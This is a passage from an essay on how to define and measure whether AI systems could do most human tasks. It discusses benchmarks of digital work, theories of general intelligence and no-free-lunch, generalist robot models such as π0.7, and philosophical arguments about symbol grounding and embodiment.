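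*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) measures abilities rather than tasks. It compares AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities, drawn from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists use to design tests. They include reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, but not bodily skill, and each counts for 10 per cent of the total. In the paper, GPT-4 scores 27 per cent and GPT-5 scores 57 per cent, with GPT-5 getting zero for storing new long-term memories. That zero lowers the total by ten points, as a zero in mathematics would, even though a worker who couldn't remember the previous day would struggle in almost any job and relatively few jobs require algebra. The score therefore can't be used to work out what fraction of human tasks a system could do.

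The imaginary system above might well qualify under Morris's definition, which would judge it mainly on its 90 per cent, but it could score very low under Nilsson's, which counts whole jobs. Both definitions are reasonable, since Nilsson was asking whether machines could replace workers and Morris and colleagues were asking how general a mind-like system had become. But they cover very different amounts of work, and the forecast for a system with a robot body needs something like Nilsson's list, with unpaid work added.

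### An eldercare robot and a hospital planner

A percentage also doesn't show what it takes to do a whole job properly. *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, a 2018 essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, replaces the usual tests of machine intelligence with two jobs. One needs a body, while the other, to paraphrase him, could be done entirely in the cloud.

The first is an eldercare worker, or ECW, a robot that helps an old man called Rodney to keep living in his own house for another ten or twenty years. It has to pick things up from the floor and throw away a used tissue but not a sock. It also has to cook, reach high shelves and, as Rodney gets frailer, lift him out of bed and help him in the bathroom. If his speech deteriorates, it has to work out what he means by "the red thing over there". If it notices that his pyjamas are wet and he asks it not to tell his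 children, Brooks expects a robot with human-level intelligence to weigh that request and be able to explain its decision.

The second is a services logistics planner, or SLP. A hospital gives it a fixed space and asks for a dialysis ward. It has to choose the machines, staff and layout, allowing for corridor widths, how a new machine gets in, where relatives wait and what happens when snow delays six patients at once. It also has to know, without being told, that people in waiting rooms get bored. Afterwards it has to defend its choices to an insurance company. Brooks adds that this must be the first dialysis ward anyone has designed, so that SLP can't copy existing ones. A reader objected beneath the essay that people usually do such things badly the first time and improve them later. The objection seems fair, because a planner that needed no second attempt would be better than a typical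 human, and the claim doesn't require that.

The two jobs overlap a good deal. Much of ECW's work is not physical. It decides whom to let in at the door, tells Rodney's daughter that he is cranky today and why, and may have to sort out its own support bills. A program on a tablet could do some of that, but a count of whole occupations would not include ECW's job, because the program could not get Rodney out of bed. SLP can work without hands only if someone else has measured the building. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, Brooks wrote that the poor state of robot hands, which could barely handle cloth, was "alright for SLP but a big problem for ECW". He wrote this years before anyone connected GPT-6 Astra to a pair of arms, so the remark is better evidence of how the two jobs differ than of what robots can do now.

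Use of AI in 2024 showed the same pattern. Tomlinson and colleagues scored each occupation by how far people had successfully used Copilot for activities like those in the job. Media and communication workers averaged 0.38, while home health aides and nursing assistants, the human counterparts of ECW, averaged 0.04. The researchers warn that the absolute values depend on an arbitrary cut-off for what counts as real use. By moving it, they could show that almost no workers, or almost all of them, had half their tasks represented in the data. The ranking of occupations is less sensitive to the cut-off, and care work is near the bottom.

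Brooks declined to set a pass mark for either job, eldercare worker or services logistics planner. He thought people could judge a system in these jobs only by challenging and evaluating it over many years. No existing test evaluates systems that way, though several now use work that people have been paid to do.

### Tests of paid digital work

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of economically valuable work, covers 44 occupations in which most tasks are digital. OpenAI checked this classification against an older one from labour economics and found that occupations with a larger share of digital tasks also scored higher on non-routine cognitive work and lower on manual work. Experienced professionals wrote the test tasks based on their own jobs. A typical task comes with files and requires a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Other professionals compare the model's version with a human expert's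 without knowing which is which. In the original results, they judged the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2.

The *Remote Labor Index*, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), reported much worse results that same autumn. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, video and data analysis, and gave AI agents the same briefs and files. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than eleven hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's, and the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. That result is a year old and covers none of the current leading models, so it doesn't measure what software can do in October 2026. But the two studies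 tested systems of the same generation, so the difference between their results shows how much the choice of test matters.

Differences in the tasks and the grading could explain the gap. The freelance projects were longer and relied more on 3D models, sound and video, while many of the office tasks end in a written document. In the office test, a grader picks the better of two documents, so a model can win with a flawed one if the expert's is worse. In the freelance test, a missing file or a flickering video fails the whole project, as it would with a client. The office result is therefore more useful for estimating how many documents software can draft, and the freelance result for deciding whether it can replace a freelancer.

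OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer through its screen. A table in OpenAI's own launch announcement of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra a score of 72.6 per cent, compared with 70.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 65.7 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and its predecessor about 75.

These scores include partial credit, and OpenAI's table gives no success rate, so we can't tell from the 72.6 per cent score what share of the tasks Astra finished. The scores also cover only the subset of tasks that work without internet access, which leaves out much of what office workers do with a computer.

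Models also do better at parts of a job than at the whole job. Astra scored 92.7 per cent on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate a named item in a screenshot of professional software, but 40.9 on OpenAI's internal set of data-science tasks. In February 2026, before any of these models came out, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer workflows, which would produce a gap like this.

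All three tests exclude physical tasks by design. They also give the system its instructions and most of its materials at the start, whereas finding out what the client wants and getting figures from colleagues may be the larger part of the work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), in which workers evaluated AI output on tasks from their own occupations, used a language model to estimate what percentage of the real task each written prompt covered. The model had instructions to lower its estimate for any prompt that left out physical work, dealing with people or gathering the information. For example, a prompt asking for a fire-drill procedure covers only a small part of running a fire drill.

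According to a meta-analysis cited by Tomlinson and colleagues, tests of AI on occupational tasks lean towards software development and don't represent the full range of work. AI products are also concentrated. When Cai and colleagues sorted 13,275 AI applications by what they do, 92 per cent fell within 6.8 per cent of work activities, and none fell under activities such as treating a patient or collaborating. Software may be able to do activities that few products cover, but for a large part of human work there are few tests and few users to report whether it succeeds.

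So none of these scores can replace the 90 per cent in the invented example. To get a real number, researchers would have to draw tasks at random from everything people do on computers, weight them by hours or wages, and count only the ones a system finished. Even then they would miss what Tomlinson and colleagues call the connecting glue between tasks. For example, an agent handling a dismissal might draft the warning, the minutes and the final letter as well as a personnel officer, but send the letter to the wrong employee.

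## Whether one model can learn many kinds of task

A single model that could do most human tasks would have to learn work as different as keeping a hotel's accounts and making its beds. Researchers have been training such general learners since at least 2022, with enough success to justify a closer look at a well-known theorem that appears to rule them out.

### A formula for general intelligence

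The most ambitious definition of a general learner doesn't mention human beings at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and express this as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent. Given everything that has happened so far, it chooses the next action, with some actions more likely than others.
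- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward.
- E contains every environment whose behaviour, including any element of chance, a computer program could describe, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
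- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit in its description, so simple environments count the most. Earning 0.1 in an environment with a 10-bit description adds about a hundred times as much to an agent's score as earning the full 1 in an environment with a 20-bit description. They base these weights on Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it is useless in every environment except chess. A program that merely keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher.

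Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test difficult to build. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights.

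The formula defines generality exactly, but its weights are the main problem in applying it to human tasks. Each weight depends on the length of the shortest program that can describe the environment, whereas the earlier calculation for digital, mixed and physical work used hours or wages. Program length has little to do with how much anybody needs the work done, so a system could in principle have a high Υ and fail at most of what people do.

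### Why the no-free-lunch theorem leaves room for generality

In 1996 David Wolpert proved a theorem that seems to rule out general learners. On yes-or-no questions, every learning method gets an average of 50 per cent right on examples it hasn't seen, if all possible problems count equally. Suppose a program has studied photographs of mushrooms labelled poisonous or safe, and must now classify two more. There are four possible pairs of answers. If all four are equally likely whatever the earlier photographs showed, any pair of guesses is entirely right in one case, half right in two and entirely wrong in the last, so even an expert on mushrooms would average 50 per cent.

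A related theorem makes no assumption about which problems are likely. It shows that every learner does badly on some task that another learner does perfectly. These results are known as the no-free-lunch theorems, and people often cite them as proof that each kind of problem needs a method designed for it.

The weak point of the no free lunch theorems is their assumption that all possible problems count equally. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that nearly all of those problems are random noise. At most one string of bits in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string itself, so a problem picked at random almost certainly has no pattern to learn. Real problems do have patterns. For example, poisonous mushrooms resemble other poisonous mushrooms. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes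 the same point, calling the assumption "misguided" when applied to the real world.

Goldblum and colleagues also trained networks designed for photographs on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, after rearranging the numbers into pictures. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures had nothing to do with each other, yet the networks still learned patterns that held for new data. Language models were also more likely to generate simple sequences of numbers than complicated ones, even before any training. A single flexible method that is biased towards simple solutions therefore seems able to learn many unrelated subjects.

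That answers the theorem, but only as an objection to general *methods*. Two copies of the same method could learn bookkeeping and bed-making separately. The theorem has no bearing on whether one network of limited size can hold both skills.

### Skill, or the speed of acquiring it

François Chollet draws a more cautious lesson from no free lunch in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He accepts that the tasks that matter in our universe are not a random sample of all conceivable ones. But a learner still needs assumptions that fit its tasks, and Chollet thinks human assumptions fit a fairly narrow range. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. They can pack shapes into a flat box, have more trouble in three dimensions and are helpless in four.

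Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill it gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. The measure covers a stated range of tasks and accounts for how much they differ from what the system has already encountered. He doesn't measure skill alone because developers can raise it by writing the solution into the program, or by supplying so much training data that the program has seen something close to every situation. His example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top professionals. Within days of the public being able to play against it, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

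Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible minds. He thinks a test of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, and that the human range is the only one people can sensibly use at present. That range suits the claim about human tasks, but his definition measures how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than how many tasks it can do. If a company trained one network on vast quantities of data for every task in O\*NET, the network might do nearly all of them, which would make the claim true, and still count as unintelligent by Chollet's standard. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts this efficiency as one sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it.

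Whether one system could do most human tasks depends partly on how many examples it needs to learn each one. Recordings of robots are much scarcer than text, so a network that needs thousands of examples of each chore may never get them. People also keep inventing new tasks, which have few examples at first.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis publicly disagreed over whether general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, argued on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general. As one example, he said people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to search through many possible lines of play, and that computers are much better. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on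 X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

Hassabis accepted the no-free-lunch argument in part, agreeing that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in whatever it is learning. But he called brains "extremely general" because, given enough time, memory and data, their architecture could in theory learn anything a computer can compute. He said the same of large AI models. He also found it remarkable that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and gone on to build airliners.

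In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors set out his side of the argument at greater length in a position paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They reply that even if a brain could compute anything in theory, a real one has limited time and memory, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. On their account, Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other people, who are bad at it.

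Much of this disagreement is about the word "general". Both sides accept that people can do an impressive range of things and that finite systems specialise. A machine with exactly the same specialisation as a human, unable to picture four dimensions and mediocre at chess, could do most human tasks whether or not that counts as "general" intelligence.

Their disagreement about what counts as evidence is more useful. Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, because they think a list of tasks to test it on would never end. By that measure, a robot that learned to iron a shirt after a few minutes' practice would be more impressive than one that came with a thousand household skills. LeCun also points out that robots still can't do what any cat can, so he would presumably count ordinary physical competence as evidence too.

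Supporting Hassabis's argument requires evidence that a system can succeed at a range of tasks nobody prepared it for, as the first chess players did with chess. Because he appeals to unlimited time, memory and data, defenders of a system that fails can always say it needed more of all three, so failure proves nothing. In practice, Hassabis doesn't treat the theoretical point as enough. Fortune (2026) reported that he told an audience at Davos that January that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence. According to The Decoder, his colleague Oriol Vinyals, a co-leader of the Gemini models, later gave a similar assessment in more detail. Vinyals thought he would probably have called today's models general AI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but he considered them still unable to learn from experience, an ability close to what Goldfeder and colleagues want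 to measure.

### How one network learns several kinds of data

Researchers usually train one network on very different tasks by converting all the data to a common format. Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), which introduced a network called Gato. They split text into fragments and gave each fragment a number, called a token. They split images into small square patches. They rounded each joint angle or motor command to one of 1,024 levels, which also became a token. A conversation and a few seconds of a robot arm's movement could then each be represented as a sequence of items, and the network learned to predict the next text or action token. To run the robot, a program converted the predicted tokens back into commands.

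Gato had about 1.2 billion weights and trained on 604 tasks. With the same weights, it could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a rough conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. On more than 450 of the tasks, it reached at least half the score of the expert it had learned to copy. In most of the simulated tasks, that expert was itself a program trained for one task. Gato showed that one network could do hundreds of unrelated tasks, but not that it could match specialists or learn without imitating them.

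What happens inside such a network depends on how the tasks pull on its weights. Suppose it has two tasks, with errors L₁ and L₂ that both depend on the same weights θ. A training step on the first task changes the weights by −η∇L₁, where ∇L₁ is the direction in which the first error rises fastest and η is the size of the step. To a close approximation, the second error then changes by

ΔL₂ ≈ −η ∇L₁ · ∇L₂

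If the two directions roughly agree, the product on the right is positive and the second error also falls, which is called transfer. Learning to fold a towel might help with folding a shirt, because both require finding the edge of a piece of cloth. If the directions conflict, the second error rises, which is called interference. A network with more weights has more room to keep conflicting tasks apart, so larger networks should have less interference.

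Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration of many robotics laboratories, tested this on real robots in 2023. It pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot and trained single models on the mixture. Where a laboratory had little data, a small model trained on the pool succeeded about 50 per cent more often, on average, than the method the laboratory already used. Where a laboratory had plenty of data, the small model did worse than a similar one trained on that laboratory's data alone. A model more than a thousand times larger did not have this problem. The collaboration concluded that the small model was too small to learn the whole mixture, which is consistent with tasks competing for a model's capacity.

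### How a robot-trained model works

Most robot-trained models now start from a network that has already learned from text and pictures. For example, the American start-up Physical Intelligence built π0.7 on Gemma3, a vision-language model from Google with 4 billion weights (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). The company added an "action expert", a smaller network of 860 million weights that takes the larger network's internal signals as input and produces movements.

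They then trained the combination on recordings. Each one contains camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, an instruction and the commands that moved the robot, which often came from a person operating it remotely. Training adjusts the weights θ to raise the average value of

log π_θ (next actions | recent observations, context)

so that the actions in the recording become more probable, given what the robot could observe and the instruction it had. The model outputs 50 actions at a time. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 and the model then predicts again, which on a robot that takes 50 commands a second means a fresh prediction every third or half of a second.

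To help prevent interference, the design keeps the action expert's errors from changing the larger network's weights while the expert learns to move. The larger network instead learns from actions represented as tokens, as Gato did. The two parts should count as one model under the test that Sun and colleagues propose, because neither was meant to produce movements alone.

π0.7 differs most from its predecessors in the context it is given. Developers of robot-trained models usually keep only their best recordings, because a network that copies a mixture of careful and clumsy work tends to average them. If half the operators pick up a shirt by the left sleeve and half by the right, a robot that averages their movements reaches between the sleeves and grasps nothing. Ai and colleagues kept the clumsy recordings and labelled them with a quality score from 1 to 5, the speed and any mistakes.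 When the robot performs a task, its instructions specify quality 5, high speed and no mistakes.

They tested this on laundry by sorting their folding data by quality and speed. They trained two models, one with these labels and one without, on each of the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of the data and on all of it, making eight in total. The models without labels could get worse as poorer data was added, while the ones with labels kept improving. Bad examples therefore did interfere with good ones, and a few words of context were enough to prevent it. The experiment covered only one task, so it doesn't show that labels would help in the same way if learning to peel carrots interfered with learning to fold shirts.

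### One generalist against several specialists

Physical Intelligence had earlier tuned separate copies of a previous model, through trial and error, to specialise in making espresso, building cardboard boxes and folding laundry. Ai and colleagues compared a single copy of π0.7 with all of these specialists, without training it further for any task, and measured success rate and successes per hour. π0.7 was competitive on every task, and it built more boxes and folded more of the varied laundry per hour than the specialists. In a second group of tasks, which included peeling vegetables, turning a shirt inside out and replacing a bin bag, it came close to matching specialists that had learned from demonstrations.

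The result needs a large qualification, because π0.7 reached the specialists' level partly by copying them. Its training data included recordings of the specialists at work. When Ai and colleagues left out all recordings of earlier models running on their own, performance on the espresso, box and laundry tasks fell significantly. A company that wanted to add another skill at this standard might still have to train a specialist first, although it could discard the specialist afterwards. The comparison was also between a newer model and older ones, and the developer ran it. Still, a single network performed several demanding physical skills about as well as networks that had only one each, a possibility that the work on Gato had left open.

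A different comparison gives evidence of transfer, where training on many unrelated chores helps a model with chores that were not among them. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of its data that covered the widest variety of tasks, and another without a fifth chosen at random, so both had the same amount of data. The version without the varied data did much worse on short tasks for which nobody had deliberately collected recordings, such as wiping a pair of headphones.

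### A shirt and an air fryer

The clearest case of transfer between robot bodies is shirt folding. Physical Intelligence had collected its folding data mostly on small, light robots with two arms, and had none from a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier industrial machines. Its model π0.7 folded shirts with the UR5e arms in 80 per cent of attempts. Operators of the small robots often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 brought the larger arms straight down.

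For comparison, ten experienced operators, with an average of 375 hours' practice on various robots, controlled the same arms remotely and tried to fold a shirt with them for the first time. They succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. With partial credit, they scored 90.9 per cent and π0.7 scored 85.6. Most people would fail less often than the operators if they folded a shirt by hand. π0.7's attempts were zero-shot only for the combination of task and robot, since its training included plenty of folding elsewhere. A second network also helped with this task by generating images of how the scene should look a few seconds later. Under the rule for one system set out earlier, the result must be credited to the two networks together.

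The dispute over the air fryer is about a stronger claim, that π0.7 can perform tasks entirely new to it by combining skills it already has. It fails when simply asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but it can do the job if a person coaches it one step at a time, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then used records of these coaching sessions to train another model to give the instructions, without collecting new recordings of arm movements. The robot did about as well with that model as with the person.

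According to Ai and colleagues, their own robot data contained no examples of the task, though similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in recordings from other laboratories. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reported that the developers had found two episodes in those recordings of a robot closing an air fryer. Other episodes, from a public collection called DROID, show a different robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside. That is most of the task, except that the task used a sweet potato instead of a bottle. Physical Intelligence considers those episodes "quite different" from what its robot did.

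Ai and colleagues concede that in a data set this large, nobody can say for certain which tasks are new to π0.7. They argue that this makes little practical difference, because a user who wants a potato cooked doesn't care whether the robot has generalised or recombined things it saw in training. That seems right for a kitchen robot, but a forecast covering most human tasks depends on how well the model does when its data contains no similar example. The best evidence that π0.7 isn't simply replaying recordings comes from a test of clearing tables. In all its training on this task, rubbish had gone into the bin and dishes into a tub. When told to do the reverse, π0.7 did much better than earlier models, which struggled.

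When someone else chooses the test tasks, a developer can't pick flattering ones, though the training data could still contain tasks very similar to some of them. X Square Robot, a Chinese company, reports that its own robot-trained model, WALL-OSS-1.0, scored 55.1 per cent zero-shot on 312 tasks chosen by evaluators. For π0.7, Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60 to 80 per cent on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot, and often above 90 per cent on tasks seen in training. The two models were tested on different tasks, so the figures don't show which is better. Both results suggest that robot-trained models can now do many tasks outside their training, but less reliably than those they were trained on.

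### Whether breadth costs depth

Goldfeder and colleagues think a generalist will always lose to specialists in the end. They argue that a system that divides limited energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, while a specialist can use all its energy on one. They compare this to ecology, where a species that can live in many habitats rarely has the ideal traits for any of them, and to markets, where firms that perform too poorly disappear.

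The argument about energy counts against a system meant to do literally everything, but human tasks are finite, and dividing energy among 19,000 tasks differs from dividing it among infinitely many. The argument also assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with others, but learning transfers between tasks. If learning to fold laundry gives a network half of what it needs to make beds, the second skill takes less effort to learn than the first. The parallel with animals is suggestive, but developers can make a network larger, while an animal can't add a billion neurons when it moves into a new habitat.

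A direct test would compare a generalist with specialists of the same size and design, using the same data and amount of computation for each task. If the generalist did worse, that would show that learning many tasks had lowered its performance at that size. The experimenters would then repeat the comparison with larger networks. If the gap shrank, the generalist had probably just been too small. If the gap stayed the same however large the networks became, that would be strong evidence for the view of Goldfeder and colleagues.

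The first half of that pattern has appeared in practice. Open X-Embodiment's small model performed worse for the laboratories that had the most data, and the much larger model recovered most of the loss. The two models also differed in design and in what they had learned beforehand, so size may not fully explain the difference. π0.7's results fit the same pattern, since it matched its specialists, but the comparison was unequal because the generalist had newer training and could learn from the specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues give reasons to expect a permanent gap but do not measure one. The field's longer history is also evidence against their view. Goldblum and colleagues describe how methods built for a single purpose, such as recognising shapes in images or sorting documents by topic, have been replaced by one general network design that can handle all of these tasks.

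Specialist systems may still do better where the last few per cent of performance matter. But the claim only requires a system to perform about as well as a typical human, and a generalist could do that even if it were worse than the best specialist at every task. Learning many tasks would disprove the claim only if it made the system worse than ordinary workers, such as bookkeepers at keeping accounts or hotel cleaners at making beds. There is little sign of that in bookkeeping and other work done on a screen. It is harder to tell with making beds, because π0.7 was shown to match specialist robots rather than human workers.

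## Whether understanding the physical world requires a body

A model trained only on text can explain how to make a bed without any physical experience of doing it. People disagree about how much such a model understands, and about whether it could learn to make the bed if it had robot arms. These disagreements mix up three abilities: thinking at all, understanding physical things, and having physical skill. A mathematician working on prime numbers is thinking, but not about anything physical. A bicycle mechanic who never learned to ride understands bicycles but lacks the skill to ride one, while a six-year-old may ride well without understanding what keeps the bicycle upright.

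Under the software forecast, the AI system needs some physical understanding. For example, it has to know how taps work to advise a caller about a leaking one, but it doesn't need hands. Under the embodied forecast, the system has a body and also needs the skill to use it. The question is whether a model that learned mostly from text and pictures can use a body once it gets one, or must have had one while it was learning.

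### Words defined by other words

Imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads to more entries, and none of them leads to a horse or a cup of tea. This is the main example in Harnad (1990), *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Harnad thinks an adult might just manage it by working like a codebreaker, with the help of a first language and some knowledge of the world. For a learner with no first language, he thinks it would be impossible. He argues that a program that only handles symbols is in much the same position:

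1. The program combines symbols according to their shapes, whatever they mean.
2. Definitions connect its symbols only to other symbols.
3. Any meaning the symbols have therefore comes from the people who read them, as with words in a book.
4. For the symbols to mean something to the system itself, some of them must be connected to things in another way.

Harnad proposed that words connect to the world through the senses. In his account, we compare one horse with another using copies of the shapes they cast on the eye. To recognise an animal as a horse, we also need the features that distinguish horses from mules, which we mostly learn from experience. The word "horse" attaches to those features. It can then be used to define other words, such as "foal" for a young horse. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that a reader who knows enough words by other means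 can learn the rest from definitions, so not every word needs its own connection to the world.

The argument applies less directly to today's models than people often assume. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad was criticising only symbolic AI, in which programs follow explicit rules for manipulating symbols. He hoped to solve the problem by combining symbols with neural networks. A language model is a neural network, but one trained only on text still faces something close to the dictionary task.

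Harnad also doesn't predict that an ungrounded program would give wrong answers. He starts from John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but follows written rules so well that his replies pass for a Chinese speaker's. If a program could do that, it could answer a Chinese company's letters whether or not it understood them, and this would count as doing a human task.

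### An octopus on the telegraph line

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) do predict failure, which makes their argument more relevant to the forecast. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs that match each expression in E with the intentions in I that a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering the speaker's intention, which usually concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on expressions has no way to learn the intentions paired with them.

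In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict one speaker's replies. It then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can answer "Cool idea, great job!", but it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Then she reports that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus cannot give her any useful advice.

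Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which generated the response "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots would do better, but most were trained on pictures and people's corrections as well as text, so their success wouldn't refute an argument about learning from text alone.

Bender and Koller's argument is weaker where it says that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies because people constantly have new things to talk about. A learner can find a rule instead. A child who has learned to add doesn't need to memorise every sum, and a reader with enough text about sticks, bears and sharp points might come up with a spear in a similar way.

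Bender and Koller also describe a result that would seem to contradict their conclusion. Some programs learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no sentences matched between them. If these programs became as accurate as those trained on matched sentences, they say, one could conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That conclusion would be consistent with their theory of meaning, but it would weaken the prediction that a system that doesn't grasp meaning must fail at the task.

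Their evidence from children is also a poor guide to what a machine needs. Dutch children who watch German television don't learn German from it, and toddlers learn words better when an adult is attending to the same object, so children seem to need interaction. But language models learned fluent English from more text than any child could read.

### A thinker with no senses

The most direct reply to the idea that thought needs a body comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In an address given in January 2023, Chalmers (2024), *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, he argues that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and cannot even form mental images. His argument has three steps:

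1. We can conceive of such a being. It might be a program with no inputs that judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.
2. If we can conceive of something, it is possible unless we find a reason why it isn't.
3. None of the likely reasons is good enough.

Some theorists hold that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience. Others hold that all thought depends on the body, on movement, or on the thinker's relations with its surroundings. Chalmers accepts that these views are plausible for some thoughts. The concept of red may well require the experience of seeing red, but there is little evidence that the concept of two requires any sensory experience.

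The second step, from conceivable to possible, is easier to doubt. For two thousand years, people could apparently conceive of dividing any angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass, which turned out to be impossible. Chalmers concedes that somebody might discover a hidden essence of thought that ties it to the senses. In that case, he says, a machine without senses would be "schminking" rather than thinking, but schminking would be on a par with human thinking in many ways. That reply may not satisfy a philosopher who wants to know what thought is, but it is enough for the forecast, because a program that completes a tax return has done the task whether or not it was thinking.

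Chalmers accepts that pure thinkers could not fully grasp *red*, *painful* or *loud*, or know how to ride a bicycle. They would understand mostly structure. For example, they could work out that orange lies between red and yellow without knowing how any of the three looks.

A pure thinker that can also send and receive language could do more. It could think about Barack Obama because the name reaches it through a chain of speakers that begins with him, just as newspaper readers can think about politicians they have never met. If that is right, the octopus can think about coconuts even though it couldn't point to one. Chalmers argues that a lack of senses doesn't rule out thinking, but he leaves open whether existing language models think at all.

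### What pictures and video add

Leading models now accept images, so they are no longer in the octopus's position. Image input meets much of Harnad's demand, since a network that reliably picks out horses in photographs has learned features that separate horses from mules. It also meets part of Bender and Koller's. They accepted that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with suitable data about the world, such as photographs, but they thought separate collections of photographs and text would not be enough.

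According to *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), Searle holds that adding cameras and microphones to his Chinese room supplies "just more Chinese", because their signals also reach the man inside as symbols. The same would apply to signals from a robot's fingertips. So if Searle is right, a body wouldn't give a system understanding either, and his argument gives no reason to prefer an embodied system to software.

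Text contains a good deal of information about how things look. Research by Ellie Pavlick and others found that models trained on text about colours arrange them in nearly the same pattern as models that also learn from images. Chalmers reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without image training on law school exams and similar tests, and that the two versions usually scored about the same.

Chalmers also cites work suggesting that researchers can adapt a text model's internal representations to control a body with only brief further training. This work is more relevant to the embodied forecast than exam results are, because exams test what people can write down, not physical skills such as picking up a wet bar of soap. Video would show a model how the soap slips and which way it falls, but not how hard the hand was squeezing.

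### Moravec's paradox

In 1961, a program by James Slagle outscored MIT undergraduates on a first-year calculus exam. By that year, Heinrich Ernst, also at MIT, had connected a mechanical arm to a computer and used it to stack blocks. Both examples come from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed the jobs of eldercare worker and logistics planner as tests of AI. Computers could help calculus students long before they could help cooks. In 2018, Brooks wrote that he could pull his car keys from his pocket without looking, but that he would not let a robot try this any time soon.

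Hans Moravec, another roboticist, described this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been improving animals' ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and that human brains devote a great deal of machinery to both. Abstract reasoning is recent, and he thought it seems hard only because we are not very good at it.

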